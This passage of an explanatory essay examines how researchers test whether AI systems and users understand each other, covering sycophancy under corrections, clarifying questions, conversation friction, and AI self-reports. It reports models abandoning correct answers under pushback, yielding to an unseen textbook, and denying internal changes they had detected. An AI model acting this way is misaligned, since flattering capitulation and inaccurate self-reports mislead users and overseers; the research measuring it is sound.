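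A model can make a mistake in maths without misunderstanding the user. If it multiplies 16 by 6 and gets 92, it has probably interpreted the problem just as the user did, and asking "Are you sure?" doesn't clarify what the user meant. Wrong answers to the unanswerable problems are more like misunderstandings, because the user has assumed something false and a careful listener would say so. But these answers don't prove that the model missed the flaw. Between 42 per cent (Phi-4) and 70 per cent (Claude) of them mentioned it before giving a number anyway.

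### Valid corrections and false ones

Basta and colleagues compared how models respond to mistaken and correct challenges, which "Shouldn't it be 36?" does not do. For each model, they selected questions that it answered the same way every time, up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then used the same wording each time to push for a wrong answer when the model had been right and the correct answer when it had been wrong.

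To separate judgement from compliance, they borrowed two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as whether a faint tone was there. *H* is the share of valid corrections that the model accepts, *F* is the share of false ones it accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

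Sensitivity is 0 if the model accepts valid and invalid corrections equally often, and rises as it favours the valid ones. Bias is negative if the model tends to accept corrections of either kind and positive if it tends to reject them.

Llama 3.3 70B accepted between 96 and 100 per cent of both kinds of correction, so its agreement gave little information about whether a correction was right. It changed only 4 per cent of its right answers when the user just asked it to double-check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, accepting at most 25 per cent of false corrections, with sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had sensitivities below 0.9.

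Forceful wording made little difference, but when the user mentioned a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to accept a correction, and four of them became worse at telling valid corrections from false ones. This happened even though the user never reported what the book said and the models couldn't look it up.

An instruction to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made models accept fewer corrections, whether valid or false. When the user claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's acceptance of false corrections from 97 to 11 per cent, but also of valid ones from 99 to 38 per cent. GPT-6 Luna also accepted both kinds less often, without getting better at telling them apart. The instruction would have looked successful to a tester who measured only how often the models accepted false corrections.

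Many published tests report only changes from right answers to wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines changes in both directions but scores only those from right to wrong, on the grounds that a change from wrong to right is not clearly an error. That is reasonable for a study of flattery, but it cannot show whether a user could correct the model.

The rates also don't show how a model came to change its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) looked for written calculations in the replies of models that had to track two changing numbers through several rounds. Under most kinds of polite pushback, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies that showed new calculations rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculations.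 When the user stated a contrary opinion, Haiku abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A changed answer that comes with new calculations is better evidence that the objection led the model to re-examine the problem.

The result can still depend on how the tester challenges the system and what they ask about. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, a model's tendency to give way to a stated opinion had almost no relation to its tendency to give way to a bare challenge. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always held firm on well-known facts, but gave way more often on logic puzzles when the user's claim took more clues to refute. A tester who used only easily checked facts, such as the day of the dentist's appointment, would probably overestimate how well an assistant resists subtler errors.

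### Training models to ask

Some models may ask so few questions because their training discouraged it. In an earlier study, Shaikh and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, a collection of paired responses that developers use to teach models which reply is better. Questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of preferred responses and 18.4 per cent of rejected ones. As the researchers trained a small open model on these pairs, the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched that of human experts less closely.

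A likely reason is that this kind of training judges one reply at a time. An immediate answer looks more helpful than a question, even if it turns out to be about the wrong Alex. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore rewarded a model for what happened later in the conversation. For each possible reply, another model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined success at the user's task, the amount of text in the conversation and a rating of how engaging it was. A question could then receive a higher reward than an answer if it led to a better result.

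The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on programming conversations and then tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous.

| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% | 1.9 | 0.66 |

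Training more than tripled the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification, but it also nearly tripled the share of clear ones. The last two columns count asking about an ambiguous question as a hit and asking about a clear one as a false alarm. By this measure, the trained model was about twice as good as before at telling the two apart, and roughly as good as GPT-4o, which asked far less often. It was still only 1.9 times as likely to ask about an ambiguous question as about a clear one.

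The acceptable number of needless questions depends on the grounding criterion, which is higher for contracts than for most calendar entries. In a study with 201 people, Wu and colleagues found that users of the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner than users of the original, but these results don't directly measure whether the model understood its users.

### How the test can mislead

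A model may have seen the test problems in training. Lachenmaier and colleagues took their problems from a collection published in 2024, so some of the models could have learned from it to refuse a problem about a row with −6 crayons. Changing the names and numbers helps, but a model may still recognise a familiar type of trick. Basta and colleagues repeated 30 per cent of their multiple-choice questions with the options reordered, to detect models that had memorised the letter of the answer. Someone testing an assistant at work can use real projects and colleagues, which are unlikely to appear in any training text.

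A system's instructions may tell it to look for ambiguities. In Madge and colleagues' experiment, the builder's prompt required the model to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a space for one. The human builders had no such reminder. The comparison therefore shows that the models could find an ambiguity when told to look for one, but not how often they would have asked without being told. A tester can run the same requests with and without the instruction and report both results.

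An assistant that questions everything will catch every planted flaw, but testers can identify it because it will also question the clear twins, the matching requests without a flaw. A specific question such as "Alex Kim or Alex Moreno?" is stronger evidence of understanding than a general request for detail. The assistant also has to act on the answer. If the tester says "Moreno" and the assistant sends the contract to Kim, the question was no evidence of understanding.

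Automatic scoring can introduce errors. Researchers with thousands of conversations to score usually use software to decide whether a reply contains a question or a correction. The program that Lachenmaier and colleagues used to detect mentions of a flaw was right 75 per cent of the time, so the differences between models on that measure are uncertain. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o label what players were doing with each remark in a video game. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with one another at 0.58 and with GPT-4o at 0.28.

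*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a similar concern, that researchers often use an automatic judge of flattery without checking it against human opinion. Basta and colleagues checked theirs by having three people label 100 replies independently. The three agreed closely on whether a model had given way (0.91), but much less on whether its explanation credited the user's message (0.47), so human labels aren't a fully reliable standard for the harder judgements either. Some results can be checked without a judge. For example, the sent-mail folder shows which Alex received the contract.

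## Judging ordinary conversations and the feeling of being understood

In most conversations with AI systems, unlike in tests, nobody writes down the intended reading beforehand, so an observer has only the transcript and whatever the person says about it afterwards.

Suppose a British office manager types "Please table the parking proposal for Thursday's meeting." In Britain, tabling a proposal means putting it up for discussion, but in the United States it means postponing it. The assistant assumes the American meaning, removes the item, and replies "Done, I've updated Thursday's agenda." The manager says thanks and closes the chat. Anyone reading the transcript would see a request, a relevant reply and an acknowledgement, but no sign of the misunderstanding.

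### Friction in 249,834 conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude works more independently.

The Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran them through a tool called Clio. In Clio, a language model reads and labels each conversation and groups similar ones, so outsiders receive only totals and descriptions of the groups.

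One question was whether a conversation contained any "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". Under the instructions, friction included misunderstandings, wrong outputs, unmet expectations, repeated rounds of clarification and failed attempts to reach the user's goal. The model found friction in 124,224 conversations, or 49.7 per cent. For each, it also described the cause and the user's response, and judged whether the friction had been productive, meaning that it led to clarification, better understanding or a better result.

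| Where the friction came from | Share of conversations with friction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | Too little detail in the request (18.8%) |
| Claude | 38.6% | Limits on what it could do (28.5%), invented information (8.3%) |
| Both | 42.0% | A vague request that Claude then misinterpreted |

Much of this friction involved no misunderstanding. If someone asks Claude to read a web page it can't open, Claude may still understand exactly what the person wants. The last row, which comes closest to misunderstanding, covers about 21 per cent of all conversations.

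The division of blame is less certain than it looks in the table, which leaves under 2 per cent for everything else on Claude's side, including misreading a clear request. Claude may have rarely misread clear requests, or the labelling model may have tended to call requests vague because they had gone wrong. The office manager's request, for example, would have been clear to a British colleague.

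### Which responses worked

Users actively tried to deal with the problem in 78.7 per cent of the conversations with friction. Shao and colleagues classified these responses by adapting the categories that Shaikh and colleagues had used for ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The most common response was direct repair, in 49.7 per cent of these conversations (coincidentally the same figure as for friction overall). Users reworded or repeated their request in 22.3 per cent, and started again within the same chat in 0.8 per cent.

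Friction was productive in 67.1 per cent of cases where users probed for a misunderstanding, for example by asking a clarifying question, and in 61.8 per cent where they attempted a direct repair. The most successful specific responses were challenging Claude's reasoning (81.5 per cent), asking for something simpler (80.3 per cent) and correcting a factual error (76.8 per cent). Rewording was less successful, with friction unproductive in 19.8 per cent of cases where users changed only the language of a request and in 40.4 per cent where they reworded it after removing an image.

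This fits the idea that a specific correction helps more than another attempt at the same message. But how users respond depends partly on what they already know. Someone who corrects a factual error has found the error, while someone who keeps rewording a request may not know what is wrong, or may want something Claude can't do. To find out whether the response itself makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign responses to people facing the same problem.

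The categories are also broader than their names suggest. "Repair" included pasting in a document that Claude couldn't open, and "active" responses included pressing Claude to drop a refusal. So the 78.7 per cent is not the share of misunderstandings that people tried to correct.

### What the labels can't show

Shao and colleagues had little opportunity to check the labels. For each question, they took ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their own labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels agreed 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers then rewrote the questions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten conversations.

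Labeling ten conversations correctly is weak evidence when the same ten guided the rewriting. Even on ten fresh conversations, a model that is right only three times in four would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The researchers also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but they measured how well the labels spread across the categories, not whether they were correct. They couldn't check the labels on the Claude data because Clio keeps individual conversations private.

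They also couldn't track a conversation from one turn to the next. They can't establish whether Claude identified the problem, changed only what was wrong, or remembered the correction later. If an assistant moved a meeting to the right day but changed its time by mistake, the labelling model might well have classified the friction as productive.

Longer conversations have more chances to go wrong. Conversations about the least serious tasks averaged 6.5 turns, and those about the most serious averaged 12.4. If every turn had a 6 per cent chance of friction, 33 per cent of the shorter conversations and 54 per cent of the longer ones would contain some. A higher rate of friction in serious work would therefore not show that Claude understood those users less well.

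Misunderstandings that nobody noticed are missing altogether. Clio would probably have found no friction in the exchange about the parking proposal, because the evidence of the misunderstanding was on the agenda, not in the transcript. Most transcripts don't even include a "thanks" like the manager's. The labelling model classed users as "blunt" in 81.5 per cent of conversations, meaning that they gave terse commands and didn't acknowledge Claude's output. When such a user stops typing, the transcript doesn't show whether they were satisfied, fed up or mistaken.

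The 49.7 per cent includes many problems other than misunderstandings and omits misunderstandings that left no sign, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often Claude and its users misunderstood each other.

### Feeling understood after a clarifying question

An observer could try to fill this gap by asking people whether they felt understood. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this feeling can easily be a poor guide to whether an answer meets the person's requirements.

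Their 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't yet stated. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the unstated preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it.

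Half the participants got a response straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. The researchers drafted these questions with GPT-5 and prepared the responses in advance, so the participants weren't talking to a live model. Software picked paragraphs that matched the participants' stated preferences, and picked at random where participants hadn't been asked for a preference.

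Each participant received three answers, one correct and two that each broke one requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might be told to buy one that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions | Effect size (*d*) |
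|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | About 0.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | About 0.3 |
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | −0.54 |
| Time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | −0.42 |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% | |
| Answers with an error accepted | 39% | 52% | |

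The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The first two values can be calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper, and Zheng and colleagues report the others.

People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, rating it 5.1 out of 7 compared with 5.7 in the other group. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had answered questions named the planted error in 30 per cent of the faulty answers, compared with 38 per cent in the other group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

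People who were asked questions accepted more faulty answers, mostly when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of those answers. When the error concerned the remaining topic, they accepted 43 per cent, close to the 39 per cent in the group that got no questions. They also named the error less often when it was in a topic they had discussed (23 per cent, compared with 37 per cent).

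### More willing to accept everything

Sensitivity and bias can be calculated from these acceptance rates by counting acceptance of a correct answer as a hit and acceptance of a faulty one as a false alarm. Without questions, sensitivity was about 0.56 and bias was 0. With questions, sensitivity was about 0.66 and bias was −0.38. People's ability to tell correct answers from faulty ones was weak and about the same in both cases, but they were more willing to accept both kinds of answer when there were questions. These values are rough because they pool everyone's decisions.

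Some of the extra acceptance was justified. In the group without questions, the software chose between preferences at random, so people had more reason to want something changed. People asked for a change based on preference in 11 per cent of answers when the assistant had asked questions, compared with 19 per cent when it hadn't. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that fits. It could help to add a third group of people who state their preferences in the opening request and get the same tailored answer without any questions.

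These results are a reason not to treat an assistant's questions as proof that it understands. Every answer in the second group, right or wrong, followed exactly two questions, so the number of questions had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no evidence about whether the answer was right. The researchers designed it that way, and a real assistant's questions might be more informative. Still, people felt better understood by software that did little more than look up the paragraph that matched each preference.

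The questions did have a purpose, since the software used people's replies. Someone who said they wanted to install the lock themselves got a lock they could install. But the software failed to combine that preference with the deadline the person had already given. An observer therefore has to check that a system acts on both the reply to its question and what the user told it earlier.

### What people count as shared understanding

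Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, asked 162 ChatGPT users what made them feel that they and the system did or didn't understand a situation in the same way. The participants pasted in up to three turns from a past conversation. The researchers asked some for a successful conversation and others for an unsuccessful one, to get a range of experiences.

They sorted the answers into eight themes. Five came up both when people described similar understanding and when they described differences:

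- fluency, or whether ChatGPT grasped the user's words and intentions
- aligned operation, or whether both seemed to share goals and methods
- fluidity, or whether the conversation hung together and adapted
- satisfaction with the outcome
- awareness of the context

The other three came up only as signs of different understanding. They were a lack of humanlike abilities, technical limitations, and suspicion about the answers.

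Several of these themes can change while the interpretation of a message stays the same. One participant thought ChatGPT had understood the situation but didn't know the current tax law. Another complained that it couldn't find an article from its full title. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither shows that ChatGPT misread the request. Conversely, someone can be satisfied with an outcome because they haven't yet noticed what is wrong with it.

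Some participants complained that ChatGPT never asked for their views or checked whether it had answered fully. If people take questions as a sign of understanding, that may partly explain why two prepared questions raised the ratings in the smart lock experiment.

Liang and Banks later developed a questionnaire, presented in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that measures how far a person believes that they and an AI system understand things in the same way. The score relies only on the person's report, so it can't establish whether the system interpreted anything as the person did.

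Liang and Banks say this explicitly and argue that the perception probably matters more socially than whether the AI really understands. That may be right for predicting who will keep using a chatbot or feel close to it. It is wrong for the parking proposal, because the residents who come to speak will care what is on the agenda. A scale like this is most useful alongside an independent check of the result, because researchers can then count the people who felt understood but weren't, and those who were understood but didn't feel it.

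### Conversations crossed without anyone noticing

People also misjudge conversations with one another. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of strangers discuss a cartoon of five celebrities by instant message for 15 minutes, while another pair discussed a different cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly switched everyone to a partner from the other pair. Messages were still labelled "Partner", but they might mention a celebrity who wasn't in the reader's cartoon.

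Afterwards, the researchers told participants that some conversations had been crossed and offered them $3 for correctly guessing whether theirs was among them. In the first experiment, 20 people looked for differences in colour between their two versions of the cartoon. In the second, another 20 discussed which of the famous people they would most and least like to spend a day with. Between 27 and 42 per cent failed to notice the switch, depending on the experiment and on how strictly the researchers chose which cases to count. Yet all 20 students and professors in a separate group had predicted that a partner would notice.

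Some of those who answered correctly were probably guessing. When the researchers ran the experiments again without any crossing, six of 20 people still said their conversation had been crossed. Across both experiments, 62 per cent of people whose conversations had been crossed said so. If 30 per cent of those who didn't notice the crossing said so anyway, only about 45 per cent had noticed it.

The samples are small and allow only rough estimates. Participants were about twice as likely to report that a conversation was crossed when it had been, and about half as likely to report that it wasn't. A report that it wasn't crossed would lower an observer's estimate of the chance that it was from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent. Someone's sense that a conversation made sense is therefore quite weak evidence that it did.

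Reading the transcript later worked much better. Four judges who had not taken part identified 19 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first experiment and 16 of the 20 from the second. They knew what to look for, had no time limit and didn't have to take part in the conversation while judging it. Their task was also easier than judging the exchange about parking, because they could see references to a celebrity who wasn't in the picture, while nothing on the page reveals the second meaning of "table".

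### Problems that people let pass

People may also notice a problem and decide not to raise it. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Some read its replies on a screen, and others heard them from a person who spoke them aloud. The researchers told some participants in advance that the replies came from a machine. People were less likely to try to repair a misunderstanding when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew that a machine had produced them.

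Most chatbot users today are in both situations, since they read text on a screen and know their partner is a machine. If the finding still holds, their transcripts contain fewer repairs than the same misunderstandings would have produced between people. However, Cleverbot was far less capable than current systems, and people may put more effort into correcting a chatbot that usually responds well.

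A misunderstanding leads to a repair in the transcript only if somebody notices it and raises it. Suppose a person and a chatbot misunderstand each other ten times, and the person notices six of these and mentions three. Two colleagues who misunderstand each other only three times, and mention it every time, will have the same number of repairs in their transcript.

This may also explain why Shaikh and colleagues found that users correct AI systems far more often than they correct human assistants. People might be less willing to correct a machine and still do it more often because there is more to correct.

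### Agreement on a good day out

When a person and a chatbot come to agree on what a word means, it can be hard to tell whether they reached a shared meaning or the person adopted the chatbot's suggestion. *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people and chatbots negotiate the meanings of words such as "good" and "memorable".

In the first, 20 people planned a "good activity" for a friend's last day in San Francisco with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The chatbot proposed that "good" meant "thrilling", and 15 people agreed. It then told them that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery had a sourdough class the next morning, but that the class wasn't thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class.

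Habibi and colleagues think the social information changed what "good" meant to these people. But perhaps these people had meant "something my friend will enjoy" all along, and had accepted "thrilling" as a reasonable guess when they had been told nothing about the friend. Learning that the friend loved baking would then change their choice without changing what they meant by "good".

The chatbot's script could not adapt to anyone, so any adjustment had to come from the person. The chatbot would have brought up the baking class whatever the person had said, so their agreement is no evidence that it had interpreted them correctly.

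In the script's other scenario, people didn't simply accept whatever was proposed. All 20 disagreed with its suggestion that a "memorable" party was a crowded one. Sixteen took into account its later statement that the family member concerned preferred small gatherings with close friends. But nine had already described a memorable party as one with close friends or fewer people, so the new information supported their existing view.

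In the second study, 16 people talked with a live language model. Its instructions were to ask for the person's definition, raise a social conflict, propose a reconciled meaning and then summarize it. One participant first described a memorable party as a celebration of a personal achievement. After the model suggested parties for other people, the participant began to talk about making guests welcome.

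Here the model could respond to what people said, but its instructions called for a reconciled meaning at the end, so it would probably have produced one whether or not it understood them. Of the 11 people who completed the final survey, seven felt it had followed their definitions and four felt it hadn't. Some participants found it pushy, and one called it "forcing".

Two partners can still come to share meaning when one adopts the other's word. Either can be the first to say "the loafer", provided that both then use it for the same shoe. An observer who finds that the person adopted the chatbot's word therefore also needs to know whether the two apply it to the same new cases, and whether the chatbot would have adopted a word from the person.

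A modified version of the study could test both. Before the conversation, the person and the chatbot would separately rank ten activities from best to worst for the friend. During the conversation, the chatbot would propose "thrilling" to a random half of the participants and "restful" to the rest. Afterwards, the person and the chatbot would separately rank ten new activities.

If people's rankings followed whichever word the chatbot had proposed, the chatbot influenced them. If the person's and the chatbot's new rankings also matched more closely than their old ones, the conversation had probably brought their interpretations together, even if only the person's had changed. To test whether the chatbot could adapt too, the researchers would have to let the person propose the word in some conversations and check whether the chatbot's rankings changed.

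### What to record in a transcript

Suppose the office manager returns to the chat an hour later and writes, "Why isn't parking on the agenda? The residents are coming on Thursday to speak about it." The assistant replies that it took "table" to mean postpone, and puts parking back on the agenda. The manager then asks it to table the heating report, and the assistant adds the report to the agenda. An observer could record the following.

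| What to record | In this conversation |
|---|---|
| The trouble source and the readings it allowed | "Table", which can mean discuss or postpone |
| How the other party interpreted it, going by what they did | The assistant removed the item |
| Who first showed that something was wrong, and when | The manager, after an hour and one unsuspecting "thanks" |
| Who worked out what the problem was | The assistant, since the manager hadn't mentioned the word "table" |
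| What changed as a result | The parking item returned and the other items stayed as they were |
| How the parties used the expression afterwards | The assistant added the heating report |
| Who introduced the meaning they settled on, and who adopted it | The manager introduced it and the assistant adopted it |

The delay matters because one misunderstanding can lead to others. Albert and de Ruiter point out that repair lets people fix problems faster than new ones build up. If the assistant had also told the residents not to come, restoring the agenda item would not have been enough.

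Judging an assistant's actions requires checking more than whether its reply was fluent or relevant. Galbraith (2024), in *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants*, put unintelligible phrases into requests to Siri and Google Assistant and sorted the responses into ten types. Some clearly showed trouble, such as asking whom to call. In another type, the assistant filled the gap with stored information about the user. In Galbraith's example, a request for directions to a street with a garbled name produced directions to the user's home. An observer who noted only that the assistant had given directions would have counted this as a success.

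Observers should also record ambiguous messages that caused no trouble, because they can't tell how often misunderstandings occur if they only collect misunderstandings. If the transcript doesn't show how someone interpreted a message, observers should mark the interpretation "unknown". Two people should label the same transcripts separately and compare their results, especially when deciding who was to blame.

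The observer should record the person's own impression in a separate column, before the person learns the outcome. After the first exchange about parking, the manager would probably have rated the assistant's understanding highly. It would have been more useful to ask, "What do you expect to find on Thursday's agenda?" The manager would have said "the parking proposal", and the observer could then have checked the agenda.

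## Checking words about the system's own states

The office manager could find out how the assistant had interpreted "table" by opening Thursday's agenda. Agendas, calendars and baskets all give two parties something outside the conversation to check a word against. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'm uncertain about the heating figures, and a little uncomfortable sending them to the residents." The manager knows what a colleague would mean by this, but can't point to the assistant's uncertainty or discomfort to check whether the assistant means the same thing.

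### The beetle in the box

In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines people who each have a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes could hold different things, or things that keep changing, and some could be empty. If the word still had a use in their language, it could not be to name the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how people used the word.

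Wittgenstein accepts that people have pains, but he rejects the idea that each person learns the word "pain" by looking inward and attaching it to what they find. If people learned it that way, nobody could tell whether two people meant the same thing by it.

Wittgenstein suggests another possibility in section 244, which is that people connect sensation words with the natural expressions of the sensation. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the passage. When a child falls over and cries, adults teach the child to say "it hurts". They rely on the grazed knee and the tears because they can't see the pain. They can also correct mistakes. If a child says "I'm hungry", refuses all food and falls asleep on the sofa, a parent may say later, "You weren't hungry, you were tired."

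People can share words for private states because those states have causes and effects that others can observe. Their reports of these states can still be wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites findings that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour and can mistake a sense of familiarity for insight into their own memory.

How much of this applies to an AI system depends on the word. "Uncertain" can be checked, because the answers a system calls uncertain should be wrong more often than the rest. "Uncomfortable" is harder to check, because an uncomfortable person may fidget, change the subject or ask to stop, and a chatbot can do only the last two. The order of learning also differs, since children cry before they can talk, whereas a language model learns what people write about discomfort before it has any occasion to apply the word to itself.

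### Why repeated self-descriptions are weak evidence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in ten new chats how it feels about being switched off, and it mentions unease every time. Repetition has many explanations besides shared meaning, and two are especially relevant here. First, a model's training text contains people describing their pains and desires, as well as papers about whether AI could be conscious, as Perez and Long (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. Second, human raters may reward or discourage particular ways of talking about itself. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts it, a system trained to reproduce human self-description will do so whether or not it tracks anything internal. The ten replies are therefore about as likely without shared meaning as with it, which gives them a likelihood ratio close to 1.

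In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares checking one private memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports are true. Comparing ten chats with one model has much the same problem, because the chats are not independent sources.

A system's consistent denials aren't reliable evidence about its internal states either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the internal states of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and asked whether it had noticed. The model usually said no, although the researchers found clear signs in its intermediate layers that it had detected the change.

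Even a correct self-description may come from evidence that anyone could use. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) use hunger as a contrasting example in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. People know that they are hungry without watching themselves, which philosophers call privileged access, while others have to judge from their faces or what they say. An earlier study found that a language model could correctly report its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Song and colleagues then found that models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

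However, shared meaning doesn't always require privileged access. Someone who says "I must be hungry, I've been snapping at everyone" has inferred their hunger from their behaviour, but still means the same thing by "hungry" as everyone else.

### Comparing reports with behaviour

The most direct substitute for pointing is to check whether the system acts as its report implies. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines that differed in five respects, including noise and price. The researchers gave each respect a random weight, but the training examples showed only which machine he preferred. In separate chats, they asked the model to state the weights, then compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

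Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because they were random, and it could not reread choices it had made in other chats.

An accurate report might still rest on a separately learned fact, just as people may know they are colour-blind only because an optician told them. Atkinson and colleagues therefore trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. In each model, they estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where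 1 means identical. This suggests that the accurate models drew partly on the same internal information for choosing and reporting.

The smaller Qwen3 models show that a report can track a state without meaning what a person would take it to mean. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. Anyone who knew this could have learned something from the reports by reversing them.

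A word can also be informative and still mislead about degree. Suppose 4 per cent of the answers an assistant calls "uncertain" are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of its other answers. The word is informative because the "uncertain" answers are four times as likely to be wrong. But a manager who takes it to mean that about one in three will be wrong will waste a lot of time checking them. The manager and the assistant share the word's meaning only once the manager can predict roughly how often such answers are wrong.

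Behaviour can provide good evidence of shared meaning for words about preferences and confidence. When the later version of Qwen3-32B reports that noise matters more to Samsa than price, a person can expect it to choose a quieter, more expensive machine for him, and it usually will. Results on whether models have privileged access to their own inner states are "mixed", according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

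### Training on reports that researchers can verify

Behaviour offers less help with "pain" or "desire". Perez and Long propose an indirect route, in which researchers would first train a model to answer many kinds of questions about itself whose answers are known, such as how likely it is to get a certain problem right. They would then test it on kinds it hadn't trained on. If it did well, they would ask about states that nobody can verify, hoping it would answer those by the same means.

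They also suggest limiting the influence of human self-descriptions in the training text and looking inside the model for a plausible counterpart to each report. For reported pain, this might be a prediction of low reward. Their checks for agreement across contexts and between similar models are weaker, because models with similar training may repeat the same borrowed phrases.

Some evidence suggests that such training can produce more than imitation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had learned to describe, but only while the two behaviours stayed similar enough.

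The proposal is weakest at its last step, because a model could learn to report everything that researchers can verify and still answer questions about pain by drawing on human writing. The earlier tests wouldn't reveal the change of method. Perez and Long say they aren't confident the approach will work, and that the training might alter the states the model is being trained to report. If it did work, it would support the claim that the reports depend on internal states. Whether "pain" referred to a state that people would also call pain would depend on what the state did.

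### Placing a concept in the model

Researchers can also create a known internal state in a model and then ask the model about it. Jack Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). He asked a model to talk about a word such as "bread" and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. Finally, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its "mind", asked whether it detected one, and added the bread pattern to its activations while it answered.

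Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model first said that it noticed a thought and then named the right concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice an injected thought.

With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A successful report after an injection is therefore at least about 6.7 times as likely as a false alarm without one. If the probability of an injection was 50 per cent beforehand, a report would raise it to about 87 per cent. The absence of a report would lower it only to about 45 per cent, since the model misses most injections.

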